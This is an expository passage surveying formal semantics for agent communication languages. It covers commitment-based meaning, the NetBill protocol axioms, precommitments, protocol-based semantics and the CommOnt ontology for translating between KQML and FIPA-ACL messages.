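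Guido Boella and colleagues, also in 2006, attached the attitudes to roles instead. In a sale, messages change the beliefs and goals of the seller and buyer roles, whatever the agents playing them privately think. Similarly, a bank's spokesman can state a position on the bank's behalf, and it counts as the bank's position even if he disagrees with it. Boella and colleagues intended the framework to accommodate both FIPA's mental definitions and the rival ones based on commitments, so that designers would not have to choose between them before writing a protocol.

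Roles can also carry rules that FIPA's definitions lack. In the plum sale, the buyer's problem was that the seller could change its mind. A protocol can specify that an agent in the seller's role may not drop a publicly stated intention to sell unless the buyer releases it. But a public intention that only the buyer can cancel is hard to distinguish from an obligation to the buyer. By then, several researchers had already been defining the meaning of messages directly in terms of such obligations, which they called commitments.

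## Commitments as public meanings, 1998 to 2004

In the social approach to agent communication, the meaning of a message is the change it makes to the agents' commitments to one another. A merchant who promises a customer a receipt is committed to providing one, whatever the merchant privately intends, and anyone who sees the messages can record that commitment. Munindar Singh argued for this approach in the late 1990s. Singh (1998), in *Agent Communication Languages*, examined why agents from different vendors, and even from different research projects, still could not communicate with each other. He proposed defining messages by the agents' social interaction instead of by what goes on inside individual agents.

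Singh noted in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that raising a hand at an auction counts as a bid whether or not the person meant to bid, and that pressing "submit" in a web shop authorises a credit card charge. Earlier AI researchers had studied speakers' intentions so that programs could work out what people meant, but this problem disappears when each message is labelled with its type.

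Singh wanted the semantics of messages to be formal, and he set three further criteria, which Yolum and Singh later applied to any representation of a protocol:

- Meaningful: messages have content and are not arbitrary tokens that merely come in some order.
- Verifiable: an observer can detect an agent that breaks the protocol without reading its source code or knowing how it reasons.
- Declarative: the representation specifies which conditions agents should bring about, not the steps by which they get there.

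A finite state machine is verifiable because every transition is visible, but it is neither meaningful nor declarative. Definitions in terms of belief are not verifiable. In Yolum and Singh's view, the tool ConGolog is not verifiable either. Its actions have declarative preconditions and effects, but they change only facts about the domain. After a quote and an acceptance, its record contains both, but not what either side now has to do.

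Singh's definitions cover more than promises to act. He took from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas the idea that a speaker makes three claims with each utterance: that it is true, that the speaker is sincere, and that the speaker is justified in making it. Singh turned each claim into a commitment. When a weather station informs a client that it is raining, the station commits to the client that this is true and that it believes it. It also commits, to the whole group of agents, that it has reason to know this. The commitment to sincerity is public, but it is no easier to check than FIPA's sincerity condition. Singh accepted this and wanted designers to build and validate protocols using only the claims of truth and justification.

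### Six operations on commitments

Yolum and Singh represented commitments as fluents in the event calculus. C(x, y, p) is a commitment by the debtor x to the creditor y to bring about p at some future time. CC(x, y, q, p) is a conditional commitment, which becomes C(x, y, p) once q holds. For example, C(merchant, customer, goods) means the merchant owes the customer a delivery, and CC(merchant, customer, paid, goods) means the merchant will owe one if the customer pays.

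Agents can do six things with a commitment:

| Operation | Who may perform it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor | The commitment starts to hold |
| Discharge | The debtor | It ends because the debtor has carried it out |
| Cancel | The debtor | It ends although the debtor has not carried it out |
| Release | The creditor | It ends because the creditor no longer insists on it |
| Assign | The creditor | It passes to a new creditor |
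| Delegate | The debtor | It passes to a new debtor |

An operation on a commitment takes effect through an ordinary event, usually the sending of a message. Event e initiates the corresponding fluent if it counts as x's creation of a commitment, and terminates the fluent if it counts as a discharge, cancellation or release. Assigning a commitment releases it and creates a new one, while delegating a commitment cancels it and creates a new one.

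Yolum and Singh let a debtor cancel a commitment, which seems odd in a system meant to hold agents to their word, but they expect the debtor to take on another commitment in compensation. They leave the form of compensation to each application and give no axiom for it. If a designer adds a cancel message and forgets to require compensation, a merchant can take the money, cancel, and end the conversation owing nothing.

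The rule that only the debtor may create a commitment protects agents from each other, because no stranger's message can put an agent in debt. Yolum and Singh's own definition of a prohibition breaks it:

```
Create(prohibit(x, y, p), y, C(y, x, G(¬p)))
```

G(¬p) means that p stays false from now on. If a client prohibits a merchant from sending advertisements, the merchant becomes committed to the client never to send them. The formula lists the merchant, y, as the one who creates the commitment, so it formally respects the rule, but the commitment results from the client's message and the merchant has done nothing. Yolum and Singh note that in many settings only roles with authority should be able to issue prohibitions, though they do not model authority. Delegation has the same weakness, since x's message makes z the debtor without requiring z to agree. In one of their NetBill scenarios,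 the customer sends the payment order to a bank, which makes the bank responsible for paying the merchant. That is reasonable if the bank has already agreed to honour its customers' orders, but the axioms would also bind a bank that had no connection to the customer.

Singh's earlier semantics had a partial remedy. In it, an agent that forbids something also commits to the group that its prohibition binds the receiver. A sender without authority can still send the message, but the sender is then at fault. Yolum and Singh's commitments cannot express this because they have only a debtor and a creditor, with no group.

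### How commitments change

Three axioms determine what happens to commitments as the facts change. Yolum and Singh number them 8, 9 and 10:

```
Axiom 8
Discharge(e, x, C(x, y, p))
    ← Initiates(e, p, t) ∧ Happens(e, t) ∧ HoldsAt(C(x, y, p), t)

Axiom 9
Initiates(e, C(x, y, p), t)
    ← Initiates(e, q, t) ∧ Happens(e, t) ∧ HoldsAt(CC(x, y, q, p), t)
Terminates(e, CC(x, y, q, p), t)
    ← Initiates(e, q, t) ∧ Happens(e, t) ∧ HoldsAt(CC(x, y, q, p), t)

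Axiom 10
Terminates(e, CC(x, y, q, p), t)
    ← Initiates(e, p, t) ∧ Happens(e, t) ∧ HoldsAt(CC(x, y, q, p), t)
```

Under Axiom 8, an event that brings about p discharges a commitment to p. Under Axiom 9, an event that brings about the condition q replaces the conditional commitment with an unconditional one. Under Axiom 10, if the debtor delivers early, so that p comes about before q, the conditional commitment ends and no new one replaces it, because the creditor never promised anything in return.

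Axiom 9 requires an event that initiates q while the conditional commitment holds. If q was already true when the debtor made the conditional commitment, such an event may never occur, in which case the commitment stays conditional.

Yolum and Singh define the messages of NetBill, a protocol for selling encrypted software, by the facts they initiate and the commitments they create. The original axioms also include the item and the price.

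| Message | Sender | Fact initiated | Commitments created |
|---|---|---|---|
| sendRequest | Customer | requested | None |
| sendQuote | Merchant | None | CC(mer, cus, accept, goods) and CC(mer, cus, paid, receipt) |
| sendAccept | Customer | None | accept, which is short for CC(cus, mer, goods, paid) |
| sendGoods | Merchant | goods | CC(mer, cus, paid, receipt) |
| sendEPO | Customer | paid | None |
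| sendReceipt | Merchant | receipt | None |

EPO stands for electronic payment order. The first commitment in a quote depends on another commitment: the merchant will owe the goods once the customer has promised to pay on delivery. (The published axiom for sendAccept lists the merchant as the creator of the customer's promise. This must be a slip, since the customer is the debtor.)

In the shortest purchase, the merchant sends the goods without a quote or an acceptance, the customer sends the payment order, and the merchant sends the receipt, which contains the decryption key.

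| After this message | Facts that hold | Commitments that hold |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | None |
| sendGoods | goods | CC(mer, cus, paid, receipt) |
| sendEPO | goods, paid | C(mer, cus, receipt) |
| sendReceipt | goods, paid, receipt | None |

When the merchant sends the goods, `goods` becomes true and the merchant promises a receipt in return for payment. The payment order makes `paid` true while that promise holds, so the merchant owes the receipt by Axiom 9. `goods` stays true because no event terminates it. The receipt then discharges this obligation by Axiom 8.

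The customer has no commitments at any point in this run, so a customer who takes the goods and never replies violates nothing under the axioms. The merchant's protection comes instead from encryption, which makes the goods useless without the key, but the fluent `goods` does not represent this.

### What the planner found

Yolum and Singh gave these axioms to an event calculus planner by Shanahan. They asked for a state in which `goods`, `paid` and `receipt` all hold for a piece of software, starting from a state with no facts and no commitments. The planner returned three runs:

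1. sendQuote, sendAccept, sendGoods, sendEPO, sendReceipt
2. sendAccept, sendGoods, sendEPO, sendReceipt
3. sendGoods, sendEPO, sendReceipt

None of the runs begins with the customer requesting a quote, and two skip the quote itself. The runs match three of the variants that a state machine for the standard order would reject.

In the longest run, the quote creates two conditional promises by the merchant. The customer's acceptance satisfies the condition of the first, so the merchant owes the goods. Delivery discharges that debt and turns the customer's conditional promise into a debt to pay. Payment discharges the customer's debt and leaves the merchant owing a receipt, and sending the receipt discharges that last debt. The quote and the acceptance added only commitments, and none of these remain at the end, so this run ends with the same fluents as the three-message trial sale.

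The equality can depend on a single Terminates axiom. If the customer opens with a request for a quote, the fluent `requested` starts to hold, and nothing in the 2003 axioms terminates it, so that run ends with one more fluent than the others. In the conference version, *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution* (Yolum and Singh, 2002), the quote terminates the request. A designer might add or omit such an axiom without much thought.

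The 2002 planner also had a different goal, in which the merchant has sent the goods and the customer owes payment. It found only two runs, one with a quote, an acceptance and a delivery, and one without the quote. A trial copy does not reach this goal because the customer has promised nothing.

The planner's flexibility has limits. In the 2003 experiment, Yolum and Singh added preconditions so that sendEPO, which sends a payment order, makes `paid` true only after delivery, and sendAccept creates its commitment only before delivery. Without such preconditions, the merchant and customer could send the goods, the payment order and the receipt in any of six sequences and still reach the goal. The designer therefore decided in advance that payment couldn't come before delivery, much as the designer of a state machine would have done. A customer can also plan a run that ends well and pay accordingly,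 but the plan doesn't oblige the merchant to do its part.

### When the customer is exposed

Without the precondition on payment, the customer can open the conversation with a payment order. The fact `paid` then holds but no commitments exist, so a merchant that keeps the money and sends nothing breaks no commitment. If the merchant sends the goods next, it creates CC(mer, cus, paid, receipt), a promise to send a receipt if the customer pays. But the customer has already paid, so no event initiates `paid` while this promise holds. The promise stays conditional, and the merchant still doesn't owe the receipt. Taken literally, the axioms let the customer create this obligation by paying a second time.

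The same three messages are safer if the goods come first, because the customer risks nothing before delivery and the merchant owes the receipt as soon as the customer pays. Yolum and Singh leave the order to the agents, since a customer who trusts the merchant may prefer to pay at once.

Paying before delivery need not be dangerous, though. Their axioms allow a further order, in which the customer pays after a quote and an acceptance but before the goods arrive:

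| Messages so far | What the merchant owes after payment |
|---|---|
| sendEPO | Nothing |
| sendGoods, sendEPO | The receipt |
| sendQuote, sendAccept, sendEPO | The goods and the receipt |

In the last row, the customer has paid for goods that have not arrived, but the quote and the acceptance give the customer a claim to them. By Axiom 10, payment also ends the customer's promise to pay on delivery. The customer is exposed when paying a merchant who has not yet promised anything. A state machine with the same transitions would show the order of the messages but not this difference.

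Commitments also help with exceptions. Yolum and Singh add a message with which the customer returns the goods. It terminates `goods` and releases the customer from the commitment to pay, so no unconditional commitment is left and the conversation can stop there. By the table of operations, however, only the merchant, as creditor, can release the customer. The customer's return of the goods therefore has to count as the merchant's release, which makes sense only if the merchant has a returns policy.

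To find violations, an observer looks for unconditional commitments that are still open when the run ends. A conditional commitment cannot be violated directly, and a lasting ban is broken as soon as the forbidden fact holds. Ordinary commitments have no deadline. A merchant that owes a receipt owes it "sometime in the future", so an observer cannot identify a violation until somebody decides that the run is over, and the specification does not define any final states. Yolum and Singh's commitments are verifiable in the sense that everybody can see which ones are open, but that is not enough to establish that one is overdue.

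### Requests that the receiver can turn down

In NetBill, asking for a quote only makes it true that the customer has asked, and has no effect on the merchant. A general agent communication language needs a better account of requests, but if a request committed the receiver, any agent could oblige any other to act. Singh's table of definitions lists a commitment by the receiver under "request", but his explanation treats it as something the sender expects, not as part of the request's meaning.

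Fornara and Colombetti (2002), in *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language*, solved this with the precommitment, a commitment object in a state that does not yet bind its debtor. A request creates a precommitment with the receiver as debtor. The receiver may do what the sender asked, accept the precommitment, or reject it. If it does none of these before a time-out, the system cancels the precommitment.

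When a client asks a weather station for the temperature within a minute, the station acquires a precommitment to inform the client. If the station accepts, the commitment becomes active, and sending the reading fulfills it. If the station sends the reading without accepting first, a rule from Fornara and Colombetti moves the precommitment directly to fulfilled. Both conversations therefore leave the client's request in the same state, although one has an extra message. The system must match the reading to the request, so Fornara and Colombetti suggest that the station refer to the request explicitly, as KQML agents do with `:in-reply-to`.

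Every commitment in this language also has a time limit. Its content is a temporal proposition, a statement that must be true throughout a given period or at some moment within it. If the period ends without the promised event, the commitment is violated, even if nobody has declared the conversation over. Fornara and Colombetti also let only the creditor cancel a commitment, so a merchant cannot cancel its own commitment to a customer.

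A proposal combines a request with a promise. Suppose a buyer proposes to pay $5 by Tuesday if the seller will deliver 50 boxes of plums by Friday. The request gives the seller a precommitment to deliver if paid. The promise commits the buyer to pay, on condition that the seller commits to deliver.

| Latest event | Seller's commitment to deliver | Buyer's commitment to pay |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer proposes | Precommitment | Conditional on acceptance |
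| The seller rejects | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| The seller accepts | Conditional on payment | Active |
| Tuesday passes without payment | Cancelled | Violated |
| The buyer pays in time | Active | Fulfilled |
| Friday passes without plums | Violated | Fulfilled |
| The seller delivers in time | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |

The buyer pays first but is better off than the NetBill customer who opens with a payment, because the seller has accepted before the money arrives. This also fixes a problem with the plum sale under FIPA's definitions, where the seller could drop its intention at any time. Here the seller can still fail to deliver, but everybody can see that it has broken a commitment.

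Observers can tell whether a commitment to deliver plums was kept only if they know whether the plums arrived. Fornara and Colombetti assume a "notifier", a component that sets each proposition to true or false, but do not explain where it gets its information. A payment through a shared bank is easy to observe. A delivery of plums is harder to observe, and checking a station's temperature reading requires a second thermometer that both sides trust. The messages alone establish what each agent has committed to, but not always whether it has kept the commitment. Amgoud, Maudet and Parsons went further and objected that social semantics, like the belief-based kind, was neither verifiable nor flexible enough for complex interactions between agents from different programmers. They proposed adding a layer of argumentation-based reasoning to the commitments.

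### Meaning as a place in a protocol

Pitt and Mamdani (1999), in *A Protocol-Based Semantics for an Agent Communication Language*, also thought that beliefs and intentions were the wrong basis for a standard, but they defined meaning through protocols instead of commitments. As Yolum and Singh describe the framework, each protocol has a set of message types and a reply function that determines which types may answer a given message. In the AskTime protocol, for example, part of the meaning of TimeRequest would be that TimeAccept may follow it. Pitt and Mamdani still used mental attitudes to connect what an agent thinks about a message's content with what it does in response, and demonstrated this with two agents built around beliefs, desires and intentions.

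An observer needs only a log to check replies against such a function. But Fornara and Colombetti pointed out that any change to the set of accepted protocols also changes what the messages mean. This is a serious drawback for a program that compares protocols. A request that a station must first accept and a request that it may answer directly have different reply functions, so they already differ in meaning, and the program has no independent standard for treating them as the same.

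In *Defining Interaction Protocols using a Commitment-based Agent Communication Language*, Fornara and Colombetti (2003) therefore fixed the meaning of each act in a library. Protocols could add rules about when agents may use an act but could not change what it does. The paper also renamed precommitments "unset" commitments and added tests for whether a protocol makes sense. Some tests concern only the diagram, which must have at least one final state and no unreachable states. Two others depend on what the acts mean. First, an agent must be able to perform every act that the protocol allows at a given state, so a protocol cannot permit an acceptance where there is nothing to accept. Second, every commitment must be fulfilled, violated or cancelled by the end. The NetBill conversation that ends with returned goods fails this second test because the merchant's conditional promise of a receipt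 is still open, but adding a time limit to the promise would fix the problem.

Their last test comes close to a way of comparing conversations. If two paths lead to the same state of a protocol, the contents computed along them must be equivalent, meaning identical except for commitments already fulfilled, violated or cancelled. For example, an agent may make a promise on its own initiative or by accepting another agent's request. The second path also leaves a fulfilled commitment, but from then on the two agents are committed to each other in the same way. But the definition also ignores broken commitments. Once Friday has passed, the seller's commitment to deliver plums no longer counts, whether or not the seller delivered. The two endings then differ only if the comparison includes whether the statement that the plums arrived is true.

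Fornara and Colombetti tried the method on an English auction, in which bidding repeats until nobody goes higher. Berges and colleagues' cycle-free systems could not represent this. The auctioneer must accept any bid above the current asking price, but promises to sell only if the client pays and no higher bid is accepted before the auction ends. Suppose the auctioneer accepts one client's bid of $100, then another's bid of $120. The condition on the $100 sale becomes false, and the commitment to the first bidder lapses without being violated. The bidder and the price change each round, so no two states have exactly the same contents. Fornara and Colombetti therefore compare states using a loop invariant, a description that stays true in every round. Here, the invariant is that the auctioneer is committed to selling to the highest bidder so far, at that bidder's price, unless a higher offer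 comes in.

The auction also uses declarations, such as opening the sale, which change conventional facts directly. Only an agent in the auctioneer's role can make them. Yolum and Singh's prohibitions lacked this kind of authority, but Fornara and Colombetti applied it only to declarations. In 2002 they had postponed dealing with orders and commands within hierarchies.

*A commitment-based approach to agent communication* (Colombetti, 2004) presented a set of acts that covered every class in Searle's taxonomy. A language can cover all of these classes without distinguishing them by their effects. In the 2002 language, informing another agent of P and promising P are the same operation, which creates an unconditional commitment to P. "The payment will arrive on Friday" therefore creates the same commitment whether it is an accountant's forecast or a promise by the person who has to pay. Searle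 separated the two by direction of fit, which is whether the words are supposed to match the world or the world is supposed to come to match the words. Fornara and Colombetti left this out of their specification, although they expected it to matter for how a system should treat violations.

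## An ontology of communicative acts

If designers define messages only by their effects, a forecast and a promise can be the same operation. A program that compares messages therefore also needs a record of what kind of act each one is. CommOnt, an OWL DL ontology from the University of the Basque Country, provides this record. *A New Mechanism for the Interoperability of Data Systems* (Bagüés, Bermúdez and colleagues, 2004) presented an early version, and Bermúdez, Goñi and colleagues (2007) described the ontology in the journal *Applied Ontology*.

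KQML and FIPA-ACL define communicative acts in different logics of belief and intention, so their formulas cannot be compared directly. In their 2004 design, Bagüés and colleagues therefore dropped the formulas and treated communicative acts as more primitive concepts, described only by what OWL can express. An agent that has beliefs and intentions can keep the original definitions for its own use. They also assumed that agents cooperate, meaning that every agent tries to do what others ask.

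### Three layers

CommOnt has three layers, from the general to the particular:

| Layer | Contents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | Searle's five classes and some general subclasses | Directive, Request, Accept |
| Standards | Message types of the standard languages | FIPA-Inform, KQML-Tell |
| Applications | Message types of one particular system | A-VitalSignInform |

All systems share the first two layers, and each system's administrators write their own part of the third. At the very top is a class that contains every communicative act, for which Berges and colleagues give this axiom:

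```
CommunicationAct ⊑ =1 hasSender ⊓ ∀hasSender.Actor
                 ⊓ ∀hasReceiver.Actor
                 ⊓ ∀hasContent.Content
```

The axiom requires every act to have exactly one sender, which must be an actor. The receiver and content are optional, but any receiver must be an actor and any content must belong to the class Content. In the 2004 version, the sender was optional too. The message format of A2A, a current protocol for AI agents, is similarly sparse. According to *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), it has basic elements such as role, parts and metadata but no rigorous definition of how to use them.

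OWL treats missing information as unknown, so an axiom of this kind cannot check that a message is complete. If a message arrives without a sender, the reasoner infers that it has one whose identity is unknown, and some other component has to reject the message.

Four of the general subclasses are the ones that matter most for requests and answers:

| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| `Request ⊑ Directive ⊓ ∃hasContent.Command` | A request is a directive with a command in its content |
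| `Inquiry ⊑ Directive ⊓ ∃hasContent.ReportAct` | An inquiry is a directive whose content is an act of reporting something |
| `Responsive ⊑ Assertive ⊓ ∃inReplyTo.Request` | A responsive is an assertive that replies to a request |
| `Accept ⊑ Declarative` | An acceptance is a declarative, with no further conditions |

Each of these axioms uses ⊑, so a reasoner cannot infer that a directive containing a command is a request. Whoever translates the message into the ontology's terms has to label it a request.

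Bagüés and colleagues introduced Inquiry to separate asking for information from asking for any other action, but another axiom weakens this distinction by requiring a responsive to reply to a request. Suppose a weather station sends a responsive that replies to exactly one earlier message, which the client labelled an inquiry. The reasoner then infers that the inquiry was also a request and that its content included a command. The ontology remains consistent, because OWL classes may overlap unless an axiom forbids it, but inquiries are largely no longer distinct from requests.

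Overlapping classes are useful for messages that do two things at once. In an ambulance example from Berges and colleagues, a hospital accepts an emergency call and asks about the accident in one message, whose class falls under both Responsive and Inquiry. A designer could likewise define a class for the weather station's message, which accepts and reports, as a subclass of both Accept and Responsive. However, the class definition doesn't tie each force to its own content, so when a message has two forces and two contents, a program has to match them by type.

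### A class from one system

The applications layer takes its main examples from Aingeru, a system for assisting elderly people at a distance. Sensors measure a person's vital signs, and agents on a handheld computer and elsewhere analyse the readings and raise an alarm if necessary. Two subsumption axioms (⊑) describe one of the system's message types, A-VitalSignInform. The first requires each such message to be a responsive with exactly one content, a proposition about vital sign data, and to reply to exactly one message, a query about vital signs. The second places the class under FIPA-Inform, so an agent built for FIPA-ACL but not for Aingeru can at least treat the message as an `inform`.

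This works only for messages going out. If a hospital's agent answers a query about vital signs in its own format, the reasoner cannot conclude that the answer is an A-VitalSignInform, again because the axioms use ⊑. For a message that changes a prescription, Berges and colleagues do use ≡:

```
A-MedicineModify ≡ Request
    ⊓ =1 hasContent
    ⊓ ∀hasContent.(Overwrite ⊓ ∃hasSubject.Medicine)
```

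Even this definition is harder to satisfy than it looks, because the reasoner must establish that the message has only one content, and a message with one recorded content might have another that nobody recorded. Unless an axiom or the translator rules that out, the reasoner will not classify the message. Designers who want a class to include messages from outside do better to require "at least one" content than "exactly one".

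### How a reasoner places an unfamiliar message

*Towards a Satisfactory Conversion of Messages among Agent-based Information Systems* (Berges, Bermúdez and colleagues, 2013) uses a later version of CommOnt and follows a query from a medical system that uses FIPA-ACL to Aingeru, which does not use that language. The query asks for the vital signs of a patient called Helen. It is a FIPA `query-ref`, which asks for the thing that fits a description, whereas a `query-if` asks whether a statement is true.

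A reasoner on the sender's side first describes the message in terms both systems share. Because the message is a FIPA-Query-Ref, it is also an Inquiry and a Directive. Its content is a ReportAct containing a referring expression, which describes what the sender wants to know. The subject of that expression is a vital sign.

Aingeru's part of the ontology contains three definitions:

```
VitalSignInfRef     ≡ RefExpression ⊓ ∃hasSubject.VitalSign
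VitalSignInfGive    ≡ ReportAct ⊓ ∃hasQuery.VitalSignInfRef
A-VitalSignQueryRef ≡ Inquiry ⊓ ∃hasContent.VitalSignInfGive
```

The reasoner on Aingeru's side works from the innermost part of the message outwards:

| Part of the message | What the reasoner already knows | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| The expression | It is a referring expression about a vital sign | It is a VitalSignInfRef |
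| The content | It is a report act containing that expression | It is a VitalSignInfGive |
| The message | It is an inquiry with that content | It is an A-VitalSignQueryRef |

Aingeru's agents can process an A-VitalSignQueryRef, so they can handle the query even though neither system's designers wrote a rule for the other's message type. Each step depends on the one before it, on a definition with ≡, and on a shared vocabulary for the subject. If the medical system had put Helen's pulse in a class it had defined itself, with no axiom relating that class to VitalSign, the first step would fail, and so would the other two. Aingeru could then recognize the message only as an inquiry.

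Partial recognition may still be better than replying with FIPA's `not-understood`. In an example from Bagüés and colleagues, agent F uses FIPA-ACL and agent K uses KQML. F sends a `request` that K perform `inform-if` on whether a mailbox is empty. The reasoner finds no KQML class for this message but establishes that it is a directive. K therefore replies with a `tell` about the directives it can perform. F learns from this reply that it can ask K about `empty`, and sends a `query-if` instead, which K understands completely.

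The second attempt succeeds only because the ontology omits part of FIPA's meaning. FIPA defines `query-if` as a request to perform `inform-if`, so F sent the same act twice in different forms. The 2004 axiom places FIPA-Query-If under Inquiry and FIPA-Request without giving sufficient conditions, so the reasoner couldn't recognise the first form. The later axiom from Berges and colleagues mentions the `inform-if` content but still uses ⊑. With a definition using ≡, F and K would probably have needed two fewer messages.

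The same reasoning can also help a sender write a message. Suppose a hospital's agent has received an alarm and needs to know where an Aingeru user is. It states that it wants an inquiry about a location, and the reasoner identifies this as Aingeru's LocationQuery. The agent can then look up LocationQuery's fields and fill them in.

### A request as a polite directive

The version of CommOnt that handles Helen's query merges the upper and standards layers into one common layer. It also takes a finer account of force from the philosopher Daniel Vanderveken, who analysed illocutionary force into six dimensions:

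- The illocutionary point is the basic purpose, such as getting the receiver to do something.
- The mode of achievement is the manner in which the speaker pursues that purpose.
- Propositional content conditions restrict what the content may be.
- Preparatory conditions are what the speaker takes for granted.
- Sincerity conditions concern the attitude that the speaker expresses.
- The degree of strength is how strongly the speaker expresses it.

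Each of the five points has one primitive force, which has no special mode and a neutral strength. All the other forces result from adding conditions, restricting the mode, or raising or lowering the strength, in any order. A request is a directive with the mode "polite". Urging is a request with its strength raised by one and the extra preparatory condition that the speaker has reasons for the course of action.

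In OWL, these dimensions can become properties of a message. Berges and colleagues require translators to assert which of the five primitive classes a message belongs to, but allow necessary and sufficient conditions for the subclasses. A designer could then define a request as exactly a directive with a polite mode, and a reasoner could classify a message as a request without being given the label. If the definition also required neutral strength, it would exclude urgent requests.

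It isn't obvious what politeness does for software, but the most useful interpretation is that it lets the receiver decline, as FIPA's rules and Fornara and Colombetti's precommitments do. The facts about Helen's message include the mode "polite", but none of Aingeru's three definitions refers to it, so a rude inquiry with the same content would be in the same class.

### Equating KQML with FIPA-ACL

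The standards layer also contains axioms that connect the two standard languages. Berges and colleagues give three examples, each of which makes a KQML class equivalent to a FIPA one:

| KQML message type | Equivalent in FIPA-ACL |
|---|---|
| `ask-if` | `query-if` |
| `tell` | `inform` |
| `achieve` | A `request` with an act of achieving in its content |

The axiom for `achieve` relates two ways of asking another agent to bring about a goal, such as a room temperature of 21 degrees. A KQML agent sends a message of type `achieve` with the goal as its content. A FIPA agent sends a `request` and includes the action of achieving the goal in the content. The axiom lets a reasoner recognise either form as the other, with little loss of the information a thermostat would need.

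The equivalence KQML-Tell ≡ FIPA-Inform is more doubtful. In 2004 Bagüés and colleagues asserted only KQML-Tell ⊑ FIPA-Inform and agreed with Labrou and Finin that exact translation was impossible in general. Berges and colleagues strengthened this to an equivalence. They grant that the standards' semantic frameworks may differ from CommOnt's, but argue that the languages share enough basic concepts for practical purposes.

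The equivalence keeps what an outside observer would notice, that the sender has put the content forward as true. It also applies to subclasses. Since A-VitalSignInform is a subclass of FIPA-Inform, it is now a subclass of KQML-Tell too, and Aingeru's readings reach KQML agents without any further axiom.

It loses the conditions for sending the message and the message's purpose. Labrou and Finin permit a `tell` only if the receiver wants to know, whereas an `inform` may be unsolicited. So when a station sends an unrequested storm warning as an `inform`, the reasoner classifies it as a `tell`, although no KQML agent could properly have sent it. Conversely, a KQML station may answer a client that it knows has already heard the news. The answer is a proper `tell` if the client wants it, but not a proper `inform`. Under the original definitions, neither class contains the other, so even the more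 cautious axiom of 2004 was too strong.

The equivalence Ask-If ≡ Query-If has a similar gap. If the station has advertised the service, a client that thinks rain is likely and wants a second opinion may send `ask-if`. It may not send FIPA's `query-if`, which is only for senders with no view at all on the question.

A reasoner will never report any of this, because CommOnt doesn't represent beliefs or wants, so the equivalence contradicts nothing in it. With this axiom, the designers chose to ignore certain differences. That is sensible for a client that only needs the temperature, but it would hide the relevant difference in a marketplace where an unsolicited message counts as a nuisance or an offence.

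### Why accepting is a declarative

CommOnt places Accept under Declarative, although a station that accepts a request for the temperature takes on an obligation, which seems to make the act a commissive. Berges and colleagues do not explain this classification.

In *Semantic Web Technology for Agent Communication Protocols* (Berges, Bermúdez and colleagues, 2008), Accept is not a subclass of Commissive, most likely because the axioms already have the request create a conditional commitment, under which the receiver will owe the action if it accepts. Sending the acceptance makes it true that the receiver has accepted, much as saying "the meeting is open" opens a meeting, and the general rule for conditional commitments then produces the obligation. A commissive, however, creates a conditional commitment of its own. If Accept were a subclass of Commissive, it would inherit that effect, and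 every acceptance would add a second commitment to the one the request created.

Another argument for keeping Accept out of the commissives is that the agent that accepts isn't always the one that acts. In *Use of Semantic Technology to Describe and Reason about Communication Protocols*, Bagüés, Berges and colleagues describe a protocol in which a patient's agent asks a doctor's agent to move an appointment. The doctor's agent may suggest a different date and the patient's agent may accept it, but the doctor's agent still has to confirm the change. FIPA uses `agree` when the accepting agent will perform the action and `accept-proposal` when the other agent will. A single class that covers both can't commit the sender to performing the action.

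The choice is a problem for anyone who uses the classes without the effects. An auditor who searches a log for commissives to find every message in which an agent took on an obligation will miss all the acceptances. The classification has also changed. In 2004 FIPA-Agree was an assertive, a kind of `inform`, which matches FIPA's own definition of `agree` as informing someone of an intention. It later moved under Accept and so became a declarative. Speech act theory evidently doesn't determine where `agree` belongs, and designers place it according to what they want a program to conclude.

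### Other uses of ontologies for protocols

Kagal and Finin (2006), in *Modeling Conversation Policies using Permissions and Obligations*, use a much smaller ontology for a different purpose. They want to write rules about what an agent may send without rewriting them for each language. The ontology's main classes are Disclose, Question and Answer, and an answer is either positive or negative. For example, to keep an agent from revealing its user's social security number, one rule prohibits disclosing the number and another prohibits answering questions about it. These rules cover both FIPA's `inform` and KQML's `tell`. The second rule is necessary because somebody could work out the number from enough yes-or-no answers. The differences between `inform` and `tell` don't matter here, since either would reveal the number.

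Kagal and Finin describe the protocol with the same kinds of rule. An agent that has received a query but not yet responded has permission to agree or refuse. Once it has agreed, it has an obligation to send either the information or a `failure`. Policies then narrow these options, and when policies conflict, a ranking determines which one takes precedence.

Their main example is a dispute in the United States, in which the chief actuary of the Medicare agency said he had been asked not to tell Democratic members of Congress what a prescription drug bill would cost. His ordinary work policy obliges him to answer Congress, but the agency head's order ranks higher. If the order is an obligation to answer negatively, the actuary must refuse. If it is a prohibition on disclosing the figure, he may either refuse or agree and then never send it. Agreeing without sending the figure obeys the order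 but breaks his work policy, which requires him to follow through on an agreement. Here `agree` counts as a positive answer, a third classification for the same act.

Kagal and Finin tested the framework in Rei, a policy language written in OWL with its own reasoning engine. The engine can determine what an agent may or must send next, but Bagüés and colleagues point out that the work does not cover how one protocol relates to another.

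Nirmit Desai and colleagues compared protocols in a 2005 paper on business processes. According to Berges and colleagues, Desai's group wrote each protocol as a set of rules with terms from an ontology. To reason about combining protocols, they translated the rules into the pi-calculus, a mathematical notation for processes that exchange messages over channels. They compared the resulting processes only for equivalence by bisimulation. Two processes are bisimilar if each can match every step the other takes and they remain bisimilar after each pair of matching steps.

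Bisimulation is stricter than comparing lists of possible conversations, because it also takes into account when an agent makes a choice. This helps a designer who wants to replace one component with another. But in ordinary bisimulation, two steps match only if they have the same label, so a process that sends A-VitalSignInform doesn't match one that sends FIPA-Inform, even if the ontology makes the first a subclass of the second.

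Bagüés and colleagues avoid this problem by describing the protocols themselves as OWL classes. A protocol has an initial state, a state has transitions, and a transition has one communicative act and one next state. Their appointment protocol adapts a general request protocol from an agent system called KAoS. Every act in it is a subclass of the corresponding act in the original, so a reasoner can infer that the whole protocol specialises the original.

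They also allow the two sides to keep proposing new dates, unlike the later cycle-free systems. OWL DL cannot express "any number of times", so they rewrite a protocol with cycles before passing it to the reasoner. This assumes that each full round of counter-offers returns the conversation to an equivalent state.

The comparison still requires the protocols to have matching structures. A station that accepts and then reports goes through one more state than a station that does both in one message, so the reasoner finds no relation between their protocols, even if the combined message is a subclass of both Accept and Responsive.

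## Initiates axioms for request, accept, reject and inform

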